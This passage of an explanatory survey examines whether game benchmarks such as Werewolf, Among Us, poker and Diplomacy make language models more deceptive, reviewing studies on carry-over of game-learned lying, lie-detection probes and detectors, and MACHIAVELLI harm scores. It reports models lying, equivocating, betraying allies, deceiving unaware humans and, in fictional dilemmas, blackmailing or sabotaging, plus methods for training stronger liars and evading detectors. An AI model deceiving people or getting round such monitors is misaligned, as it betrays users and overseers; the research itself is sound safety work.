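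The effect of prize money is easier to see. The ARC Prize contests of 2024 and 2025 each attracted more than 1,400 teams. The 2025 winners scored 24% by training a small model on artificially generated puzzles, a specialised effort like Project Debater but smaller. ARC-AGI-3 shows that a public benchmark game can attract a lot of work and be beaten within months, but it has no conversation and no opponents to mislead. Only a popular game of persuasion would show how the same attention affects persuasion.

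### Which routes the evidence supports

A benchmark can steer research through the choice of algorithms, through money and careers, through reusable data and tools, or through direct training. Reusable data is the easiest of these to dismiss as a source of persuasion and concealment. Meta's collection of Diplomacy conversations has almost 13 million messages. Even at a generous 100 words each, that would be about 1.3 billion words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), so the whole collection would have been about 0.01 per cent of the training data.

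Algorithms from game research probably had a small, indirect effect. The persuasive models don't use Cicero's planning methods or the regret tables of poker programs. But GPT-4 became much better at outwitting a hypothetical suspicious burglar when it reasoned step by step. If poker research helped reasoning models arrive a little sooner, it probably also hastened the kinds of deception that take several steps of thought. Researchers could also have learned from Go that more thinking time improves performance, so this effect didn't require a game with bluffing.

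Money and publicity draw people to a benchmark, as IBM and the ARC contests show, but they can't explain abilities that models had before public rankings for lying existed. Any effect of the Werewolf ranking would show up in models developed after February 2026, and it would be hard to separate from general progress.

Direct training has the weakest record so far but the most potential. No lab is known to have trained a general-purpose model to win a game of deception. But Hackenburg and colleagues made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as GPT-4o by selecting its replies for persuasiveness, though this also made it less accurate. A lab that used a persuasion game as a training target could plausibly get a similar gain. Training without games can also create such an incentive. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, a survey led by researchers at Peking University,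 argues that badly specified rewards can favour deception in many kinds of training, because a model may score better by hiding what it is doing.

Persuasive and deceptive models would most likely exist by now even if researchers had never worked on any games but chess and Go. This conclusion is firmer for persuasion, because experiments on tens of thousands of people have identified what makes models persuasive. For deception, it rests on invented stories and on simulations with models whose training is secret. An effect of the games would be hardest to rule out for the ability to keep up a false identity over a long game, as in Blood on the Clocktower.

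## Do abilities built for a game carry over to other uses?

Abilities built for a game can carry over to other uses because people reuse the method behind them, as when poker research reached the US Army. They can also carry over unintentionally, when training on a game changes how a model behaves on other tasks. Contracts and press releases document the reuse of methods. The evidence on changed behaviour is thinner and comes from a few recent experiments, mostly on small language models.

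### Poker methods in defence

Tuomas Sandholm, who built Libratus and Pluribus with Brown, founded two companies to apply his laboratory's research. In July 2019 Carnegie Mellon University announced that the companies held exclusive licences to strategic reasoning technology that the laboratory had developed over 16 years. Strategic Machine applies the technology to poker, other gaming, business and medicine, while Strategy Robot applies it to defence and intelligence.

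In late August 2018, about a year and a half after Libratus beat the professionals, Strategy Robot received a two-year US Army contract worth up to $10 million. According to Slashdot's *A Poker-Playing Robot Goes To Work for the Pentagon*, which quotes a report in Wired, the contract supported the Defense Innovation Unit, which tries to speed up the military's adoption of new technology. Sandholm wouldn't discuss specific projects, which included at least one other government contract, but said the company's technology could handle simulations that involve deciding where to place military units. It is unclear from these accounts whether the Army ever used the software or what the company did after the contract ended.

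Poker methods suit the task of placing units because, like poker, it rewards being unpredictable. Suppose a commander can guard only one of two depots, worth 3 and 1, and an attacker who can't see the guard will raid one of them. If the commander guards the more valuable depot with probability *p*, the attacker can expect to gain 3(1 − *p*) by raiding it and *p* by raiding the other. These are equal when *p* = 3/4, and the commander then loses 0.75 on average whichever depot the attacker picks. The same reasoning sets the bluffing rate in Kuhn poker.

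But someone has to supply the depots' values of 3 and 1. In poker the rules do this, because a chip is worth the same to every player. In a war, the commander can only guess what each depot is worth to the enemy, and the enemy may also have options that nobody put into the calculation. The guarantee of a minimum result therefore applies only to the game as the programmers defined it.

The Army Research Office helped pay for the work on Pluribus, along with the National Science Foundation. The U.S. Army's *Army game-theory research better allocates military resources, fight cancer* presents poker as an accessible example of planning without complete information and compares bluffing to military strategy. It lists cybersecurity and "defense posturing" among the possible uses.

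Facebook, which employed Brown by then, did set a limit on defence use. Pluribus contained some poker-specific code that Carnegie Mellon and Facebook had written together for the study. The university said this code would not be used for defence applications, though both parties could use it for anything else. Quartz wrote that this clarification might seem odd for a card-playing computer, and gave Strategy Robot as the reason for it.

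Pluribus incorporated large parts of the technology and code that Sandholm's companies had licensed, and the restriction on military use didn't cover those parts. Brown and Sandholm also described their search method in *Science*, so other programmers could write their own version for military use without the restricted code.

### Why a chess engine carries nothing over

DeepMind used the same algorithm for Go and chess but trained a separate network for each game, so only the method carried over. A chess engine can only take in a position and put out a move, so it can't apply what it has learned about sacrificing a bishop to a task like answering email.

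Programs built specifically to deceive in games can also depend on conditions that are missing elsewhere. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) examines a program by Aitchison and colleagues that misleads other players about its role in games like Werewolf. The program needs a fixed set of players with identifiable roles, a limited set of visible actions, and opponents who update their estimates of who has which role. None of these conditions is present when a con artist deceives a victim, and the paper puts the program in its lowest risk category.

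A language model uses the same network to speak as a werewolf in the game Werewolf and to answer customers' questions, so training it on the game changes the weights it uses for both. It might learn a narrow rule, such as lying when the instructions make it a werewolf, or a broad one, such as saying whatever brings a reward. Both rules could win the same number of games, so researchers couldn't tell from its score which one it had learned.

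Narrow training can have broad effects. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) summarises the best-known case, in which Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers on about 20% of unrelated tasks, compared with none before. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that a model behaved dishonestly when misaligned examples made up as little as 1% of its further training data.

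Training a model to lie in a game may affect its other behavior less than training it to write insecure code did. Betley and colleagues also trained a version in which the user asked for the insecure code for a computer security class, and that model didn't become broadly misaligned. Lying in Werewolf is similarly permitted, since all the players have agreed to be lied to.

### From Kuhn poker to mathematics

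The best-known evidence that game training carries over concerns reasoning rather than honesty. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game, then tested them on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science, that had nothing to do with the games. All three games were zero-sum, so even the negotiation game offered no shared gains, unlike ordinary bargaining.

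One model played both sides and received a reward only at the end of each game, of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. This creates a difficulty when one side has an advantage, because the model may get credit for its seat instead of its play. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a running average *b* of the results for each role in each game, and trained the model on

*A* = *R* − *b*,

where *R* is the result of the game. If the model has been averaging −0.2 in the weaker seat, a win there counts as 1.2 and a loss as −0.8. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped reasoning before they moved. Their replies shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and their scores on the reasoning tests fell.

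The researchers also trained copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model. The table gives average scores on the eight tests.

| Model | Before | After imitating a stronger player | After self-play on three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
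| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest Qwen model's score to 43.4%, which accounts for most of that model's gain. Liu and colleagues suggest that the games taught habits also useful in mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 classify 290 games and 46,792 solutions to maths problems. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, which makes sense because few maths problems call for them.

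Models that had already been trained to answer questions gained much less than those that hadn't. The three models that gained 8 points or more were base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little or no training in answering questions. The two with such training gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. The leading labs' models have had far more of it, so training on games this simple would probably improve them little.

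A few of the individual gains are also less impressive than they look. The smallest Qwen model's score on one competition exam rose from 9.6% to 19.7%, but the exam has 30 problems, so it solved about three more. Researchers have also found that Qwen models can improve at maths even when rewarded at random. Liu and colleagues cite this work and checked for the effect by training against an opponent that moved at random. Performance collapsed, which suggests that the quality of the opponent mattered.

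The models also played a game they had never seen, Truth and Deception, in which one player tries to get the other to believe a false statement. The base model won 49.6% of its games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. It won 81.6% after training on Kuhn poker, 82.8% after training on the negotiation game, and 79.9% after training on noughts and crosses. Since noughts and crosses involves no bluffing, most of the gain must have come from something more basic than skill at deception, perhaps from learning to follow a game's instructions and think before moving.

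Games with more players are harder to learn from. *SPIRAL*'s games have two players, so a win or loss is fairly good evidence of how well each one played. In a social deduction game, a win or loss also depends on teammates, votes and other players' mistakes. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* concludes that, as a result, training on wins and losses alone doesn't reliably produce general skill at such games.

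### Werewolf training and honesty outside the game

He, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a fairly direct test of whether learning to deceive in a game makes a model less honest elsewhere. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, they trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on Werewolf and two other games with a hidden team. The model first imitated winning turns by stronger models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini. It then learned by reinforcement from wins and losses, playing 288 games before each update. After 180 updates, or roughly 52,000 games, its win rate against the much larger Gemma 3 27B had risen from 33% to 81%.

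During this training, the model changed how it deceived. When it played on the hidden team, it accused players despite having information that they were innocent in 22% of its speeches after the imitation stage and 40% after 240 updates. The share of speeches with claims that contradicted its information fell from 13% to 7%, excluding one game where the researchers couldn't count such claims fairly. An accusation is safer than a false claim about the facts because the record of the game can't disprove it.

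He and colleagues then tested the model on AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an AI assistant has a reason to hide bad news. The untrained model told an outright falsehood in 62% of them. This fell to 47% after the imitation stage and to 31% after 240 updates. But partial lies, in which the model concealed something or answered evasively, rose from 27% to 45% over those updates. If the remaining conversations were truthful, they made up about a quarter of the total both before and after those updates, and the researchers found no statistically significant change.

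By this measure the model's honesty did not change. It replaced lies that people can check with omissions they may never notice, much as it had in the games. Someone buying a used car can look up a false claim about it but doesn't know to ask about faulty brakes that were never mentioned.

It is less clear that the lying in the games caused the change. The main results compare the model with its earlier stages, not with a copy that had the same amount of practice at games without lying. Any training that made the model more careful with its words might have had a similar effect. The drop from 62% to 47% could also have come from copying models that were already better behaved. The training had also gone on too long by 240 updates, when the model's win rate on three unfamiliar games had fallen from 54% to 45% and nearly 9% of its actions in them were malformed.

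The model's gains in deception didn't carry over well either. On the hidden team, its win rate against Gemma, the opponent it trained against, rose from 52% after the imitation stage to 74% after 180 updates. Against an unfamiliar model, Qwen3.8-27B, it stayed at 37.5%. Much of what the model learned about lying seems to have been specific to Gemma.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a similar difference between how often a model lies and how well it lies in business conversations. The model lied in 21% of test conversations. Training it to favour the business raised this only to 23–25%, and training it to be honest lowered it to 17–18%. Both changes were within or close to the margin of error. Training that specifically rewarded deception could make the lies more successful in some conversations without clearly making them more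 frequent.

A model's behaviour in a game may also reveal habits it already had. *Four Bridges* (2026) describes a game in which models deceived each other without being told to, and suggests that the same dispositions would appear wherever the incentives are similar. That suggestion is speculative, since the researchers didn't train models on the game.

### How far training for good behaviour spreads

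AI labs have done more work on getting good behaviour to carry over. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model. The model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime 22% of the time in fictional dilemmas that gave it the chance.

Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in dilemmas very similar to those in the test lowered its rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. However, training on situations so close to the test didn't improve the model's results on separate audits of its behaviour.

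Training worked better with quite different data, in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. These examples matched the best result from the near-copies of the test with about 1/28 as much data, and the model also did better on a separate audit. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate went back up to 19%. They conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can do more than showing it the action.

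A model trained to win at Werewolf learns what works without being given reasons for doing it. Kutasov and colleagues' lesson was that good behaviour carries over less when it is taught without reasons. If that also applies to bad behaviour, lies learned in Werewolf might not carry over to other uses. But the insecure code in Betley and colleagues' experiment came without reasons too, and training on it changed the model's behaviour well beyond coding.

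*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports another encouraging result. A model rewarded for a range of beneficial traits did better than one given the same amount of computing on 44 of 53 independent tests, including several of honesty. Its average gain across all 53 tests was 9.1 percentage points.

Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is less optimistic. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results. Their most obvious approach generalised poorly, and they found better ones by trying many versions of the data.

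Results from two labs seem to differ on how long such effects last. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories about well-behaved AI systems and on documents about Claude's values, and the improvement survived later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar experiment in which documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in situations like those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear once the model had been trained to reason. On more realistic tests, models trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same as models trained on documents about misaligned AI. The labs used different models, documents and tests, any of which could explain the difference.

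Later training might erase whatever habits a model picked up from Werewolf if OpenAI's result holds for games, but the habits might remain if Anthropic's does.

### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would start with identical copies of one model and give each a different kind of practice. Some copies would practise maths, and the rest would play the same game against the same opponents for the same number of updates.

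| Training | What a comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
| Werewolf, always as a werewolf | Whether practice at lying affects honesty elsewhere |
| Werewolf, always as a villager | Whether playing the game has an effect without a role that requires lying |
| Maths problems, with the same amount of computing | Whether any reinforcement learning would do the same |
| Werewolf, always as a werewolf, with a reminder that lying is acceptable only in the game | Whether explicit permission keeps the lying in the game |

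The researchers would then test every copy in conversations where telling the truth would put it at a disadvantage, such as when selling a defective product. They would first have to check that the model knew about the defect, so that they didn't count mistakes as lies. They should also record omissions and ask the other party afterwards what they believed.

A small effect would take many conversations to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise in deception from 20% to 25%, using the usual test for statistical significance, the researchers would need about

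7.84 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

conversations for each kind of training. They would also need to train several copies of each kind. When He and colleagues repeated their main training run, its win rate on unfamiliar games after 180 updates was 38%, compared with 54% the first time. With a difference that large between two runs of the same recipe, a single copy of each kind would prove very little.

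A university could run this experiment on a small model, since *SPIRAL* needed only eight graphics processors. The companies that build the largest models would have to repeat it on those models, and test the copies again after the usual safety training. If the copies trained as werewolves deceived people more than those trained as villagers, and safety training removed the difference, the main danger would come from people who train open models on such games without safety training.

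## Can detection and negotiation be improved without improving deception?

Practice at Werewolf or Diplomacy is easier to justify if it makes models better at catching lies than at telling them. A bank could use lie detection to stop fraud, while a fraudster would have less use for it. If practice improves both skills, fraudsters benefit too and can target people who have no AI to protect them. The dispute over games of deception therefore depends partly on whether researchers can improve detection without improving deception.

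### Two studies of Among Us

In the video game Among Us, crewmates do chores around a spaceship while impostors hidden among them kill them one at a time. When somebody reports a body, the survivors discuss it and vote on whom to eject. For their paper *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had 18 language models play 2,054 games of a text version. Each game had five crewmates and two impostors, played by randomly chosen models.

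Each model received separate Elo ratings as an impostor and as a crewmate. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated well above smaller models as impostors, but the two groups had similar ratings as crewmates. The researchers concluded that frontier models were improving at deception rather than detection.

Part of that gap may come from team size. A crewmate is one of five, so its teammates can outvote even an excellent detector, which pulls the crewmates' ratings closer together. An impostor has only one teammate, and it can also win without fooling anyone, by killing quickly or surviving until time runs out.

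Mirakhor (2026) tried to measure deception itself in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, using 21 mostly newer models and more than 8,700 games. Before and after each discussion, the software asked the crewmates how likely each player was to be an impostor. An impostor's deception score is the average fall in the crewmates' suspicion of it. If three crewmates suspect it at 30%, 40% and 50% beforehand and at 40%, 45% and 65% afterwards, suspicion has risen by 10 points on average and the score is −0.10. A crewmate's detection score increases as its estimates get closer to the truth, up to a maximum of 1.

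The table gives results for games in which copies of one model filled every seat. Impostors won the games that the crew didn't.

| Models | Crew's win rate | Detection score | Deception score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 3–4 billion parameters | 64% | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Open, 8 billion | 65% | 0.79 | −0.03 |
| Open, 26–70 billion | 83% | 0.83 | −0.10 |
| Commercial, cheaper versions | 77% | 0.83 | −0.08 |
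| Commercial, top versions | 77% | 0.84 | −0.10 |

All 21 models had negative deception scores, so on average their impostors were under more suspicion after a discussion than before it. Mirakhor concludes that larger models are better at detection but not at deception. The last column exaggerates this difference, because a larger model's impostors also faced crewmates who were better at detection. But deception also didn't improve with size when different models played each other.

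Those mixed games also cast doubt on the earlier ratings. A model's rating as a crewmate correlated strongly with its detection score (0.81). Its rating as an impostor correlated only weakly with its deception score (0.22, which could be chance) and more strongly with a measure of how well it killed and survived (0.47). The reasoning models in the 2025 study may therefore have been better at killing crewmates than at deceiving them.

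Mirakhor's version of the game made lies harder to get away with, though, because the software checked players' claims about where they had been against its own records and told the listeners when a claim was false. It also gave each impostor an alibi and three lies to choose from, because impostors without this help sometimes confessed. The deception score also covers everything said in the discussion, so a skilled liar who limited the damage from an eyewitness could still score below zero.

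An older result suggests the opposite. *Lies We Can See* (2026) recounts that in Hoodwinked, a text-based game that O'Gara introduced in 2023, stronger models became better deceivers mainly by talking more persuasively. So it is still unclear which skill grows faster as models improve, and win rates for the deceptive role are a poor way to find out.

### Training the honest side

Comparing finished models can't show what training on a game would add. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Liu and Xia (2025) first trained only the crewmates in a version of Among Us with four crewmates and one impostor, using a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. Before training, the crewmates won less than 20% of their games. Rewarding them for winning helped a lot, but they still struggled to identify the impostor.

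The researchers then added separate training for listening and speaking. For listening, they asked each crewmate between messages who the impostor was and trained it towards the right answer. For speaking, they rewarded a crewmate according to the effect of its message:

reward = *B*(after) − *B*(before),

where *B* adds up the probabilities that the living crewmates assign to the true impostor. If three crewmates put those probabilities at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 before a message and at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 after it, *B* rises from 0.9 to 1.4 and the speaker earns 0.5.

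With both additions, the crew won twice as often as it did after training on wins alone. Most of the improvement came from listening, and relatively little from the speaking reward. This is encouraging for defence, because a model can practise listening without practising persuasion.

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* also found that direct training improves detection. Training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to infer players' hidden teams from a partial transcript of the game Avalon raised its accuracy from about 55% to 78%. On a similar task in Werewolf, its accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Other models improved too, though generally by less.

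Better detection can still help deceivers. In Avalon, the evil team can lose the main part of the game and still win if its Assassin correctly names Merlin, a hidden member of the good team. When researchers trained a model in four roles, rewarding only wins, the Assassin was the only one that improved clearly and steadily. It learned to say very little during the game and focus on the final guess. A fraudster could use the same detection skill to tell which customers have become suspicious.

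Speaking is harder to separate from deception. Sarkar and colleagues' reward gives an invented sighting the same 0.5 as a real one if both have the same effect, and their crewmates sometimes made up evidence against the impostor. Reversing the reward's sign makes it suitable for training a liar. The researchers did this to produce stronger impostors, which learned to accuse innocent players in the crewmates' style. After several rounds of training on both sides, the crew still won 51–56% of the time.

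The game software records where every player was, which offers a partial remedy. Mirakhor's version rejected statements about things the speaker couldn't have seen, which helped cut crewmates' false accounts of events from 26% to 8% of their statements. A developer could likewise withhold the speaking reward for such claims. But this wouldn't stop a player from misleading others with vague or selective statements. Milkowski and Weninger found in *Lies We Can See* that language models playing Among Us mostly deceive by equivocating rather than telling outright lies.

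Persuasion without good judgement can also hurt the honest side. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* tested written instructions, with no further training, on villagers in Werewolf. Instructions to keep track of who might be a werewolf helped all five models. Instructions to plan how to influence others lowered one model's win rate from 21% to 12%, possibly because the model rallied the village against the wrong people. With both sets of instructions, the same model won 34% of its games. A developer who wants honest negotiators therefore has reason to train them to read other players before training them to persuade.

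### Looking inside the liar

A developer can also look for deception in a model's internal activity, which doesn't require making any player better at the game. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso did this with a probe, a simple formula that turns the numbers inside a neural network into a score for how likely the model is to be deceiving. They trained the probe on examples in which a model had been told to pretend to be honest or dishonest, then applied it to records of Among Us games, which weren't in its training data.

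Such detectors are usually judged by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen deceptive example higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception, measured against labels from another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which rated the players' outputs.

These figures may overstate how well the probe detects lies. Impostors know their role from their instructions, and crewmates almost never lie, so a probe that recognised only the impostor's role would look like a good lie detector. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their methods might work for such "uninteresting reasons". Their probes also failed to pick out wrong answers to ordinary factual questions. The researchers suggest that this is because a model reading a wrong answer isn't trying to deceive anyone.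 If so, the failure is less worrying.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a test set for checking whether a probe detects lies or only recognises impostors. It contains statements by impostors and crewmates in Among Us, some false and some not. Because crewmates rarely lie, the researchers had models replay 1,616 situations as crewmates with an added instruction to state a particular falsehood. A probe that only recognises impostors would miss these lies and wrongly flag truthful statements by impostors. However, the set leaves out statements that mislead without asserting anything false, which seem to be the most common form of deception by models in the game.

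The researchers could detect deception this way but not prevent it. When they tried to make impostors more honest by adjusting features of the model's internal activity linked to honesty, small adjustments changed nothing and large ones made the model hallucinate. A probe also requires access to the model's internals, so it can help a company monitor its own system but can't help a customer check a suspicious message from someone else's.

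### Spotting an offer that is too good to be true

Someone who sees only the message can still judge whether the offer makes sense. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a deception detector for Diplomacy based on this idea. The detector translates a message into the moves it proposes, then uses Cicero's estimates of how well each player will do.

Suppose Austria asks Italy for help with an attack and promises to leave Venice alone. The invented figures below show each country's expected share of the points.

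| Italy's move | Austria's move | Italy's share | Austria's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to its own plan | Keeps its promise | 15% | 14% |
| Helps Austria | Keeps its promise | 22% | 18% |
| Helps Austria | Takes Venice | 8% | 25% |
| Keeps to its own plan | Takes Venice | 12% | 13% |

The detector calculates three differences:

- The **bait** is what Italy would gain by accepting if Austria were honest: 22 − 15 = 7 points.
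- The **switch** is what Italy would lose if it accepted and Austria broke its promise: 22 − 8 = 14 points.
- The **edge** is what a treacherous Austria gains because Italy accepted: 25 − 13 = 12 points.

All three numbers are large here, so the offer is attractive, risky for Italy and useful to a liar. A small neural network combines these numbers with the message's wording to determine whether to flag the message.

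Wongkamjan and colleagues tested the detector on 1,000 messages, including 80 lies, from games between people who had marked their own lies. The detector flagged 20 messages, and 19 were lies. With so few flags, the long-run share of correct flags could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%. On a larger collection of games, in which reviewers compared players' promises with their moves, 73% of its flags were correct.

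A language model that read the messages, with a summary of the board and Cicero's predicted moves, did much worse. It flagged 455 of the 1,000 messages, and 412 of those were truthful. Anyone relying on it would soon learn to ignore the warnings. The researchers want warnings to be rare enough that people stop and question a suspicious proposal. They call this "friction", and a DARPA programme on friction in conversation funded both their work and that of Sarkar and colleagues.

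The detector missed 61 of the 80 lies. In 41 of those cases it had no specific deal to evaluate, for instance because a player was feigning loyalty or making a false excuse. Correcting its translations by hand raised the number of lies it caught only from 19 to 24. The detector also measures the opportunity to deceive rather than the intention. Its one false alarm was about an offer from Germany, which could have gained by betraying Russia but kept its word.

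A deceiver could run the same calculation in reverse to find an offer that gives it a large advantage and gets past the detector. Wongkamjan and colleagues warn that their work could help future systems hide deception. Still, the method seems to favour defence, at least for now, because Cicero could already estimate what a betrayal was worth, while the person receiving its messages had no such help. Outside a board game, the hard part would be estimating what each side stands to gain, because a program can't learn this by playing thousands of rounds of a particular house sale.

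### Does winning at Diplomacy require lying?

Diplomacy doesn't require players to lie, so a model could in principle become a better negotiator while remaining honest. Human players lie fairly rarely. In the 12 games that Wongkamjan and colleagues drew on, players marked 842 of 17,289 messages as lies, or about 5%. But a rare lie can decide a game, as it did for DeepMind's agents that broke contracts.

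General-purpose language models can now play the full game of Diplomacy, including its negotiations. In 2025 the media company Every launched AI Diplomacy, in which models play the seven powers, to see whether systems designed to be faithful assistants would keep their word when competing. *AI Diplomacy*, the makers' launch text on Product Hunt, reports that they tested 18 models and that OpenAI's o3 won by lying and betraying other players, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus "refused to betray anyone—even when losing".

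The contrast suggests that lying helps a model win, but it is weak evidence. The launch text promotes the project and doesn't count lies or broken promises. The two models also differ in many ways besides honesty, and o3 may have chosen better moves, as Cicero did. Results also depend on the prompt. Every's *To Improve LLMs Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* reports that GPT-5's results jumped when the organisers switched to an aggressive prompt. Aggressive play needn't involve lying, but a model's behaviour under one prompt may be a poor guide to its behaviour under another.

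A fairer test would have the same model play many games with an instruction to keep every promise and many without it. The difference in results would measure how much honesty hurts the model's play. Small research groups can now run such a test, because *Democratizing Diplomacy* provides software that lets a 24-billion-parameter model reliably finish games without special training.

Cicero succeeded with messages that mostly matched its plans, which suggests that honesty may weaken a negotiator only slightly. But requiring Cicero to keep every promise would also have stopped it from changing its plans after it made a promise.

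## How the choice of a benchmark could weigh misuse and alignment

A lab or funder usually has to choose a game with incomplete evidence. Nobody yet knows how far lying learned in a game carries over outside it, and researchers have only partly separated the ability to detect lies from the ability to tell them. But labs and funders rarely have to accept or reject a game for every use. An organiser can publish a ranking, a lab can test models on the game privately, and a developer can train a model on it. A game that suits one of these uses may be a bad choice for another.

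### Five questions about a game

The disputes over poker, Diplomacy, Werewolf and Hanabi suggest five questions to ask before adopting a game:

1. What does a player have to do to get the top score?
2. Does the benchmark deceive people who haven't agreed to it?
3. Does it score defence, such as spotting lies, separately from deception?
4. Would training on the game add to what models can already do?
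5. Who can get the game software and the systems trained on it?

The table answers them for the four games as researchers have actually run them.

| | Two-player poker | Diplomacy | Werewolf | Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What earns the top score | Betting, including bluffs, that opponents can't exploit | Gaining centres through alliances, and sometimes by betraying an ally | Lying well as a werewolf and catching liars as a villager | Giving hints that teammates read correctly |
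| Deception without consent | None, since the professionals knew they faced a program and expected bluffs | Yes in Meta's league, where players didn't know Cicero was in their games | None in Game Arena, where every player is a model | None |
| Separate score for defence | No, only chips won | No, only a share of the points | Partly, through ratings by role | Not applicable, since teammates have no reason to lie |
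| What training might add | Little outside cards, apart from some general reasoning in small models | Practice at keeping an ally while planning to drop them | Skill at keeping up a false identity | Coordination with strangers or private codes, depending on the scoring |
| Availability | Published methods, but no code for Pluribus, the six-player successor | Outside researchers have run copies of Cicero | Public game software and match records | Public game software and training methods |

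Diplomacy's problem with consent comes from how Meta ran its league, not from the game's rules. Wongkamjan and colleagues avoided it by telling their players about the bot, which made the games somewhat less realistic. A lab could keep most of the realism by asking players beforehand to consent to games in which some opponents might be unidentified bots.

How much a game adds to a model's abilities depends on the model as well as the game. Leading models already out-argue champion debaters, so a persuasion game may add little to their ability to persuade. But a small open model became about 50% more persuasive when researchers had it choose its replies for persuasiveness.

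### Which verdicts depend on disputed evidence

The people who played Diplomacy against Meta's Cicero didn't know it was an AI, which is a reason to object whether or not the game made any later model more deceptive. Other judgments depend on the disputed evidence about causation, carry-over and separability.

| Disputed point | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Do benchmark games lead labs to build more deceptive models? | A public ranking for Werewolf needs a strong justification, because labs will compete on it | The ranking does little harm and tells outsiders something useful |
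| Does lying learned in a game carry over to other uses? | Labs should not train general-purpose models as werewolves or as treacherous Diplomacy players | Such training mostly produces better players of the game |
| Can models learn detection without learning deception? | Labs can train models on the villagers' side, particularly on listening | Training on either side of Werewolf also helps liars |

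Someone might think that rankings have little effect, that lying learned in a game carries over to other settings, and that models can learn to detect lies without learning to tell them. That person would keep the Werewolf ranking, refuse to train models as werewolves, and fund practice at detecting lies. Someone who disagrees on all three points would object to the ranking but not to the training.

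Considering misuse and alignment hardly changes the assessment of poker as a benchmark, because bluffing in poker is a matter of how often a program bets with weak hands. It changes the assessment of Hanabi only if the private codes that programs develop also worked outside the game, where they would help programs collude.

Testing finished models privately is acceptable whatever the answers, because playing a game doesn't change a model's weights. Publishing the results is a little riskier, because a developer who collects text from the internet could end up training on lies from thousands of games in Game Arena's public match records.

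### Scoring how a model wins

Most benchmark games score only the result. MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, also scores what a player does along the way. It consists of 134 text adventures with more than half a million scenes. In each scene, a model reads a passage and picks one of the listed actions. It earns points for reaching the game's goals.

Pan and colleagues used language models to label the scenes for harmful behaviour, then used the labels to calculate how much power a player sought, how much it harmed other characters' wellbeing, and how often it committed ethical violations such as deception or theft. Each score was a percentage of the average for players who chose at random. If random players averaged 40 violations in a game and a model committed 32, the model scored 80, and lower was better. They found some tension between collecting points and behaving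 well, but they could steer models towards less harmful choices, and a model could do reasonably well at both.

Combining the two kinds of score into one number would hide a value judgement. Suppose model A earns 60 points with a harm score of 110, and model B earns 55 points with a harm score of 80. If the combined score is

points − *w* × harm,

then A ranks first when *w* is below 1/6 and B ranks first when it is above. Publishing both numbers leaves that choice to the reader.

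*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared MACHIAVELLI results with general ability across a couple of dozen chat models. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and −1 when the orders are reversed. With scores arranged so that higher meant safer, the correlation with general ability was −0.46 for power-seeking, −0.50 for harm to others and −0.53 for violations. Scores differed little between models, but the more capable ones tended to behave somewhat worse, which a ranking by points alone would not have revealed.

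The organiser of a Diplomacy benchmark could publish the share of promises each model kept alongside its share of points won. This would work less well for Werewolf, because a werewolf has to lie, and counting lies would penalise a model for playing its role.

### A copied StarCraft bot

An incident in October 2026 showed what a score based only on wins can miss. In the StarSkirmish contest, each language model has an hour to write a C++ bot that plays the strategy video game *StarCraft: Brood War*. The bot then gathers resources, builds an army and fights without further help.

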